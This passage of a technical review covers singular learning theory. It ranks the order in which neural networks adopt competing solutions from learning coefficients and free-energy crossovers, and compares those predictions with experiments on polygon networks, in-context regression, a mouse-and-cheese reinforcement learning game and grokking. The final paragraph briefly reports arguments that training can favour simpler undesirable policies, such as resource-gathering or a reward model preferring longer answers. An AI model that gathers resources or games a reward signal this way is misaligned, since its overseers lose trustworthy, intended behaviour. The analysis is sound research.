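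Trying a few more settings at random is a poor substitute for a complete list. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) states that the local coefficient is lower semi-continuous, so it can be lower at a special point than everywhere around it, but never higher. The lowest values can therefore occur at crossings that a generic construction misses.

Software can't yet fill this gap. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact learning coefficient for any polynomial with rational coefficients, but only in two variables. For general networks with one hidden layer, Watanabe gives only an upper bound, known to be tight for one input and one output. Most lower bounds will therefore come from arguments specific to one task, like the one showing that any network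 computing tanh(x) + tanh(3x) has λ ≥ 2.

A long search without improvement is some evidence that a construction is near the best, but it proves nothing.

A lower bound is easier to prove if B means one particular algorithm, because the bound has to cover fewer settings. But a different algorithm with the same behaviour could then produce the capability earlier than the ranking implies.

### How far an error in λ moves a crossover

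Near a crossover at n examples, a 1% change in Δλ moves the crossover by log n / (log n − 1) per cent, which is 1.10% for A. An error in λ_A is a larger percentage of Δλ than of λ_A, because Δλ is λ_A minus S's coefficient. If λ_A is 66 instead of 60, a 10% error, Δλ rises by 15% and the crossover moves from 42,600 to about 49,750, or 17%. If λ_A were 24, a 10% error would change Δλ by 60%.

Each unit of λ moves A's crossover by about 1,180 examples. It moves B's crossover, which is near 72,800 examples, by about 615, because B's larger loss gap offsets an extra unit of complexity with fewer additional examples. An error in the loss gap has the same relative effect as an error in Δλ, in the opposite direction. The gap depends on S's loss on the future data and, for a rare skill, on how often the relevant inputs occur, though people tend to treat it as known.

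If the estimates have random errors, the forecaster can calculate the probability that A comes first. Suppose the estimates are 20, 60 and 120 for S, A and B, with independent standard errors of 1, 5 and 10. A comes first if the margin λ_B − 2λ_A + λ_S is positive, and here it is 20. The margin's standard error is the square root of 1² + 10² + 10², about 14.2, because the error in λ_A is doubled. The margin is therefore 1.4 standard errors above zero, which gives A about a 92% chance of coming first if the errors are normal. This probability doesn't account for systematic errors, which are usually the larger problem with samplers.

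### What the formula leaves out

Even exact learning coefficients can give the wrong order, because the free energy has other terms. Adding one nat to the constant term moves A's crossover by about 110 examples and B's by about 55.

**Prior width and curvature.** Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, treat the sampler's restoring force as a prior with standard deviation r. A direction with curvature μ contributes its full ½ to the estimated learning coefficient only when nβr²μ is large, so doubling the prior's width has the same effect as quadrupling nβ. The direction adds ½ log(1 + nr²μ) nats to the free energy. For large n this is approximately ½ log n plus ½ log(r²μ), and the second term is part of the free energy's constant term because it does not depend on n.

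The worked crossover implicitly sets r and μ to 1. Doubling r adds 0.69 nats for each constrained weight. If λ is exactly half the number of constrained weights in each solution, A has 80 more constrained weights than S, and B has 260 more. Doubling r then moves A's crossover from 42,600 to about 48,700 and B's from 72,800 to about 82,600, so A's still comes first.

A difference in curvature can reverse this ranking. Suppose B's 260 extra weights have a curvature of 0.01, which is roughly what to expect if they matter on one input in a hundred. Each then adds 2.3 nats less to B's free energy, and B displaces S at about 38,700 examples, before A does, even though B's coefficient really is 150.

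A solution can have many copies in the same network, because hidden units are interchangeable. Watanabe shows in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) that the combined free energy of K regions is at most log K below the lowest free energy among them, and exactly log K below if they are all equal. In a network with 100 tanh units, a solution that needs 10 distinct units has 100!/90! placements, times 2¹⁰ for flipped signs, which lowers its free energy by about 52 nats. For one that needs 20 units, the reduction is about 104 nats, so this term favours the more complex solution.

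The multiplicity m contributes the term −(m−1) log log n, which lowers the effective coefficient at n examples to λ − (m−1)/log n. With m = 2, this term subtracts 2.4 nats at A's crossover and moves the crossover by about 260 examples. Only a large multiplicity makes much difference. With m = 11, as for one function in the polynomial example, the shift would be about 2,600 examples.

The constant has more effect when n is small, as with the pentagon and the hexagon. Chen and colleagues also calculate a crossover from a variant of the square to the pentagon, which occurs at 327 examples without a constant and at 380 with a constant of 1.6 nats.

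### When errors cancel

The order doesn't change if the estimates for S, A and B are all too high by the same amount or the same factor. A shared amount cancels in the differences, and a shared factor multiplies both ratios equally, moving both crossovers in the same direction. So a crude method can still rank solutions correctly if its error is the same for all three.

A network with 100 tanh units, one input and one output comes close to this. Let S output zero and need no units, and compare two solutions that need 19 and 36. Aoyagi's formula gives the exact values:

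| Units needed | Counting bound | Exact λ | Counted difference from S | Exact difference from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (S) | 50 | 5 | – | – |
| 19 | 59.5 | 23.5 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| 36 | 68 | 40 | 18 | 35 |

The counting bounds are between 1.7 and 10 times too high. But the difference in λ from S is 1.89 times as large for the 36-unit solution as for the 19-unit solution, whether we use the counting bounds or the exact values. Counting therefore puts the two crossovers in the right order for almost any pair of loss gaps. It predicts both crossovers too early, because it makes both differences about half what they should be. An upper bound on a new solution's λ gives an upper bound on its crossover only if the value subtracted for S isn't too high.

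The usual practice is to measure S by sampling and to count weights for A and B, because the network hasn't found them yet, but then the errors no longer cancel. Suppose the sampler gives the correct 20 for S, and counting gives 60 for A and 90 for B. The ratios are 4,000 and 3,500, so B comes first. If both counts are twice the true values, the coefficients are 30 and 45 and the ratios are 1,000 and 1,250, so A comes first. It would be better to count weights for S too, and use the sampled value to check how loose the counting is.

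Using the same architecture and method for both estimates isn't enough to rank the solutions reliably if they differ in kind. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that samplers err differently at very degenerate weights than at typical ones. Cullen and colleagues froze the input weights in the formula for one solution but not the other, and the formulas gave the reverse of the order they had measured. Even a sampler that always ranks two networks correctly by λ, the property Hitchcock and Hoogland tested for, would not rank A and B by crossover, because B has the higher coefficient whether it comes first or second.

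### Reporting a ranking

1. Name the current solution, the network and the data distribution, and say that "first" means first to displace that solution in the posterior. Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts what gradient descent selects.
2. Give an interval for each coefficient, and mark each end as proved, measured, extrapolated or unknown. An unknown lower end is zero, and an unknown upper end is half the parameter count.
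3. Give an interval for each loss gap.
4. Calculate the earliest and latest crossover for each solution, using the same value of λ_S for both at a time. If λ_S lies between 18 and 22, B's coefficient has to exceed 102 for A to be certain of coming first. Choosing the worst λ_S separately for each solution would raise this to 106 for no reason.
5. Repeat the calculation with a plausible range for the constant term.
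6. For each input, find the smallest error that reverses the order.
7. Rank the solutions only if the order holds throughout the intervals. Otherwise, state the order with its condition, or abstain and name the result that would settle it.

For A and B, taking the bounds as the best guesses, step 6 gives:

| Input | Value used | B comes first if |
|---|---|---|
| λ of B | 150 | below 100 |
| λ of A | 60 | above 85, which the bound rules out |
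| Loss gap of A | 0.01 | below 0.0062 |
| Loss gap of B | 0.02 | above 0.0325 |
| Typical curvature of B's extra weights | 1 | below about 0.016 |

A ranks first unless B's coefficient is below 100 or its extra weights have low curvature. Nobody has ruled out either possibility, so an unconditional ranking isn't justified. The most useful next step is to look for a smaller construction of B or prove that none exists. Refining A's bound alone can't settle the order, because without a lower bound for B, B's coefficient could still be lower than A's.

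Chen and colleagues set a good precedent for withholding a ranking when the estimates are too uncertain. Where they had only sampled estimates of the coefficients, they drew each free-energy curve with a band of one standard deviation on either side. Small changes in the coefficients or constants greatly shifted the crossings at small n. They call their analysis of two of these transitions inconclusive, although training had passed through both.

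### A capability described only in words

Many forecasts concern capabilities for which nobody has constructed a solution, such as noticing a contradiction in a long document. For a network with a million weights, the theory guarantees only that λ is between 0 and about 500,000. Suppose the skill lowers the average loss by between 0.0001 and 0.01 nats. The crossover could then be anywhere from the first few examples to about 128 billion. Any rival solution with a crossover in that range could come before or after it, so the procedure gives no ranking.

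A more precise description helps, but even a simple skill is hard to define. Ji and colleagues chose bracket matching for their study of Pythia-1B because it has a known algorithm with exact values for every intermediate step. With four types of bracket, the model predicted the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the positions they scored. But at most of those positions an opening bracket was also a legal continuation, and predicting one accounted for 77% of the errors. Among the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time. Whether the model "can match brackets", and how much further its loss could fall, depends on which measure the forecaster picks.

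One can replace the described capability with a narrower task for which someone can construct a solution, such as finding two sentences that assign different dates to the same event. The procedure then applies only to the narrower task, so the report should name that task, not the original capability. A bound for the narrower task is neither an upper nor a lower bound for the original capability, which may need much more machinery or may come from a general mechanism that makes the narrow construction unnecessary.

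Two capabilities can be ranked without coefficients if every network that passes the test for the first must also pass the test for the second. The second then can't arrive later than the first. For example, a network that finds contradictions anywhere in a hundred-page document also finds those within a single page, as long as the hundred-page test includes them. This ranking doesn't give the sample size at which either capability arrives, and the two may arrive together.

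## Predicted orders compared with what training did

Ranking solutions by their crossovers gives the order in which a Bayesian posterior should adopt them. Only a few experiments show whether gradient descent finds them in the same order, and in most of these the researchers estimated the coefficients after training, when they already knew the order. The main exception is the experiment on a network that arranges features as polygons, where they derived some of the coefficients from theory.

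### The polygon network

This network has 18 weights and biases, few enough for Chen and colleagues to write its loss as a formula and search for critical points, where the slope is zero. They list 18 kinds of solution for six features and don't claim to have found them all. The solutions differ in their biases and number of corners. If a polygon leaves a feature out, the network can still output a constant 1/12 for it, which lowers the loss a little. A large negative bias can switch off a corner of a square, which raises the loss and lowers λ.

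| Solution | Loss | Exact λ | Sampled λ | Overtakes the row above at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one corner off, two constants | 0.153 | unknown | 4.1 | – |
| Square, one constant | 0.104 | unknown | 5.8 | about 190 examples |
| Pentagon, no constant | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 | about 240 |
| Pentagon, one constant | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 | about 1,590 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 | about 200 |

The crossovers are computed from exact coefficients where they exist and sampled ones elsewhere, and they include the prior's contribution. Chen and colleagues put the plain pentagon's crossover at 380 examples instead of 240 because they took its λ to be 2 higher than the square's, close to the difference between the sampled values. The hexagon overtakes the plain pentagon at 601 examples and the pentagon with a constant at about 200, so the pentagon with a constant never dominates the posterior. The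 posterior should move from squares to the plain pentagon to the hexagon.

Chen and colleagues ran gradient descent from 30 random seeds, starting close to a square and making 4,500 passes through 1,000 training examples. About a quarter of the runs moved from one solution to another. Every move lowered the loss and raised the sampled λ, and one run went through the first three rows of the table in the predicted order. After the pentagon, the observed and predicted orders differ. Gradient descent sometimes added the constant to the pentagon, but it never went from the pentagon to the hexagon. At 1,000 examples, the free-energy formula ranks the hexagon first, the plain pentagon second and the pentagon with a constant third, about 11 nats behind the hexagon.

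The shape of the loss probably explains this. The left-out feature's bias doesn't affect the loss while it is negative, and raising it from zero to 1/12 lowers the loss. Reaching the hexagon requires the sixth vector to grow from zero while the other five move from 72 degrees apart to 60. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss near the plain pentagon is a sum of squares in suitable coordinates, so no small change lowers it.

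They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that whenever training moves from one solution to another, there is a sample size at which the posterior's preference between those solutions switches in the same direction. The converse doesn't hold, since the posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon but training didn't make that move. Training can also move between solutions at a sample size below the one where the posterior switches. In their experiments, the pentagon gained its constant, although the posterior's preference between the versions with and without the constant doesn't switch until about 1,590 examples.

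The list of solutions predicted the pauses in training better than the coefficients predicted their order. Another 400 runs started from samples from the posterior for 100 examples, and their loss levelled off at values that matched solutions on the list.

### A detour through ridge regression

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a larger network with two competing solutions. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on sequences of 16 examples. Each example pairs an input of eight numbers with a noisy linear function of it, and the network has to infer the function from the earlier examples. The function for each sequence comes from a fixed list of M functions.

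One solution is ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear function. The other, specialised solution compares the sequence with the M functions on the list and averages them according to how well each fits. For finite M, the specialised solution always has the lower loss on the training distribution, but its advantage shrinks as M grows. Carroll and colleagues expected its λ to grow with M, because there is more to store. The free-energy formula then suggests that training should go straight to the specialised solution when M is small, pass through ridge regression first when M is intermediate, and stay at ridge regression for a very long time when M is large.

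Training roughly matched this prediction. Networks trained with M up to 128 ended at the specialised solution, and those with M of 362 or more ended at ridge regression. For M between 16 and 128, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Their error on functions outside the list was lowest at step 2,570 for M = 16 and at step 14,700 for M = 128, and rose afterwards. The sampled λ of the specialised solution increased with M and overtook that of ridge regression at around the smallest values of M for which networks approached ridge regression first.

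This is good evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity in a real transformer, but it isn't a forecast, because other researchers had already reported the detour in 2024 and Carroll and colleagues measured the coefficients on fully trained networks. The sampled λ of the specialised solution also stopped growing above M = 32, which they hadn't expected. They suggest that the trained networks may implement that solution only approximately. The sampler used nβ = 30, so it measured λ at about the resolution of 30 examples, while the network trained with M = 16 had trained on 2.6 million sequences by the time it began to move away from ridge regression.

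The formula predicts that ridge regression should eventually be replaced by the specialised solution at every finite M, but the networks with M of 362 or more kept using ridge regression throughout 150,000 steps and 154 million sequences. Carroll and colleagues list possible reasons without reaching a conclusion: too little capacity, too little training, a loss of the network's ability to keep learning, or a real difference between training and Bayesian inference. Since no run reached the specialised solution at these values of M, nobody can sample its λ there. Extrapolating from smaller M would require choosing whether λ plateaus, as it does in the measurements, or grows, as the explanation assumes.

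### A mouse that can skip a stage

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Regret, the shortfall in average reward compared with the best policy, replaces the loss, and n counts episodes. At policies that are locally but not globally best, the theorem needs an extra condition that must be checked case by case.

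Their test is a game in which a mouse moves around an 11 × 11 board until it reaches a cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in a share 1 − α of the episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Finding it in T steps earns γ^(T−1), so a smaller γ makes delay more expensive. Training paused at up to three policies:

- **Wandering:** move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
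- **Corner-seeking:** take a shortest path to the corner, collecting the cheese if it lies on the way.
- **Cheese-seeking:** take a shortest path to the cheese.

Elliott and colleagues estimated λ for 25 networks trained at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. They chose these settings because the largest share of runs showed two transitions. If the time limit on episodes rarely matters, the regrets below follow from the rules of the game.

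| Policy | Mean sampled λ (standard deviation) | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering | 28.4 (5.7) | 0.513 |
| Corner-seeking | 126.2 (47.0) | 0.373 |
| Cheese-seeking | 328.7 (85.2) | 0 |

Regret falls and λ rises from each policy to the next, as Elliott and colleagues predicted. Under the formula, the posterior should favor corner-seeking at some point only if the increase in λ per unit of regret removed is larger for the second transition than for the first. This ratio is about 700 from wandering to corner-seeking and about 540 from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking, so on these averages the posterior should jump directly from wandering to cheese-seeking, at about 5,000 episodes. It would favor corner-seeking at some point only if that policy's λ were below 110, and the estimate of 126 is too uncertain to rule that out. The coefficients therefore don't predict the order that most of these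 runs followed, but they don't clearly contradict it.

Training did skip corner-seeking at some other settings. Elliott and colleagues tried 12 combinations of α and γ with 14 or 15 seeds each. No runs showed the corner-seeking stage with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, and only some did with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7. The formula correctly predicts the direction of this effect. At γ = 0.98, the highest λ for which it predicts a corner-seeking stage falls from about 124 at α = 0.4 to 106 at α = 0.7.

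In every run, the sampled λ also declined slowly during the cheese-seeking stage, while the policy hardly changed. A λ measured soon after a solution appears can therefore be higher than the value it settles at.

### Modular addition: the final solution and the waiting time

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used the parameter norm (the length of the weight vector) instead of λ to predict which of two solutions training would end with. They call a solution efficient if it produces large outputs, and so confident answers, with a small norm. Weight decay penalises the norm, so it should favour the more efficient solution.

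Efficiency and λ measure different things. Training with weight decay minimises the loss plus α|w|²/2, where α here is the strength of the decay. With n examples, this means searching for the highest peak of a posterior whose prior is normal with variance 1/(αn). λ describes how much volume surrounds a peak. One solution can therefore have a higher peak than another but hold less of the posterior probability.

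Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To measure memorisation alone, they trained some networks on random answers. They found that the norm a memorising network needs for a given output grows with the number of training pairs, while the norm a generalising network needs stays the same. Below some critical number of pairs, memorising should therefore need the smaller norm. To test this, they trained networks on the whole addition table and then continued training on part of it. When the part was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.

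They also looked for a balance between the two solutions. Of 200 training runs on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy, which was 83% in one example. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully.

These results support the prediction about where training ends. They don't establish the order in which solutions appear, because a fresh network usually memorises first even when the general rule is more efficient.

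Lakkapragada tried to predict the waiting time, the number of steps between memorising and generalising, from the change in free energy. The proposed formula makes the waiting time exponential in that change, based on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to the energy it requires. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them generalised. Among these, the fitted line of log waiting time against the change in free energy sloped downwards with a low R², and Lakkapragada counted the slope as support for the formula.

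The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The formula as printed gives an upward slope if its temperature factor is positive, and the definition of the free-energy change gives it the opposite sign from the one in the text. A downward slope fits the verbal version of the hypothesis, that larger drops take longer, only if the change is the final free energy minus the initial one. The fit also leaves out the 332 networks that hadn't generalised, which probably include the longest waits. In chemistry, the waiting time depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which the difference between their energies doesn't determine. Lakkapragada names a method for estimating the barriers but leaves it to future work.

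The same test on 60 polygon networks was inconclusive. Lakkapragada defined a transition as a stretch of training that contributed at least 10% of the total fall in loss. The fitted slope was upward with smoothed loss curves and downward with a cruder way of finding transitions.

The sine-wave comparison, which Lakkapragada reports in a footnote, doesn't help predict an order, because its two models have different weights and don't compete within one posterior.

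### Why training can depart from the Bayesian order

A posterior covers all weight settings at once, however far apart they are, while gradient descent has to move between them. Chen and colleagues say that a posterior transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier in the loss. They add that the move from pentagon to hexagon may still be possible, with a low probability per step.

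The starting point affects how fast each solution develops. Varma and colleagues show this by simulating a network with two ready-made solutions, one memorising and one generalising, each multiplied by an adjustable strength. The strength is the product of two numbers, the first of which starts at zero. Gradient descent increases the first number at a rate proportional to the second, so the strength initially grows in proportion to the square of the second. Starting the second number ten times smaller makes the solution develop a hundred times more slowly at first. When the efficient generalising solution started out developing slowly, the simulated network memorised first and generalised later. When both solutions started at the same speed, it generalised immediately. Each solution's efficiency was the same in both simulations, so the change in order came from learning speed alone.

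Random seeds can have a similar effect in real networks. Varma and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between seeds and suspect that the initial weights determine which version of an algorithm training finds. For example, a network that learns addition modulo p can use different sets of frequencies.

A larger learning rate makes gradient descent noisier, as do smaller batches. In a simple model of this noise, the rate of crossing a barrier is proportional to e^(−height/noise). If two solutions lie behind barriers of 4 and 6 times the noise level, the run is about seven times as likely to cross the lower barrier first. Doubling the noise reduces this to less than three times. So the learning rate could affect which solution training finds first as well as how long that takes. Lakkapragada included the learning rate and batch size in the formula's temperature factor but didn't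 measure how the factor depends on them.

Weight decay changes which solutions are stable. With a fixed prior, the weight norm enters the free energy only through the constant term, as in the polygon network. But ordinary weight decay adds a penalty to the average loss, which is equivalent to a prior that narrows as n grows, so the norm matters at any sample size. This can favour a solution with a small norm over one with a small λ. Other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete for that reason.

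Finally, the n in the formula is the number of examples, not the number of training steps. Elliott and colleagues relate the two by counting every episode the network has seen as an example. In the polygon experiments, n stayed at 1,000 however long training ran. Nobody has proved a relation between the posterior after n examples and the weights after a given number of steps.

### Model sizes, tasks and the missing ranking

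| Work | Network | Task | Source of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 18 weights and biases | compressing six features | theory for three solutions, sampling for the rest |
| Lakkapragada | one hidden layer; polygon networks | addition modulo 53; compressing features | sampling during training |
| Varma and colleagues | one-layer transformers | addition modulo 113 and nine other tasks | none: parameter norm |
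| Carroll and colleagues | two-layer transformers, 2.65 million weights | inferring a linear function from examples | sampling after training |
| Elliott and colleagues | 15 convolutional layers | a board game with 14,520 states | sampling during training |

All these tasks are synthetic, and researchers could describe the competing solutions in advance or recognise them from the network's behaviour. Researchers have estimated λ by sampling in language models with billions of weights, but they have not done so for competing solutions and then checked the order in which those solutions appeared.

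Nobody seems to have published a ranking of a large model's future capabilities or dispositions by estimated learning coefficient. The closest work is an argument by Elliott and colleagues that training can favour an undesirable policy if it is simpler than the intended one. By the free-energy formula, the posterior can put more weight on the undesirable policy when its λ is lower by more than n/log n times its extra regret. Their worked example is corner-seeking. A designer who stopped training at that stage would have a mouse that ignores most of the cheese. They also suggest that gathering resources could be simpler for an agent to represent than a separate strategy for each environment, and that a reward model could learn "longer answers are better" because that is simpler than judging quality. They give no coefficients for these two cases.
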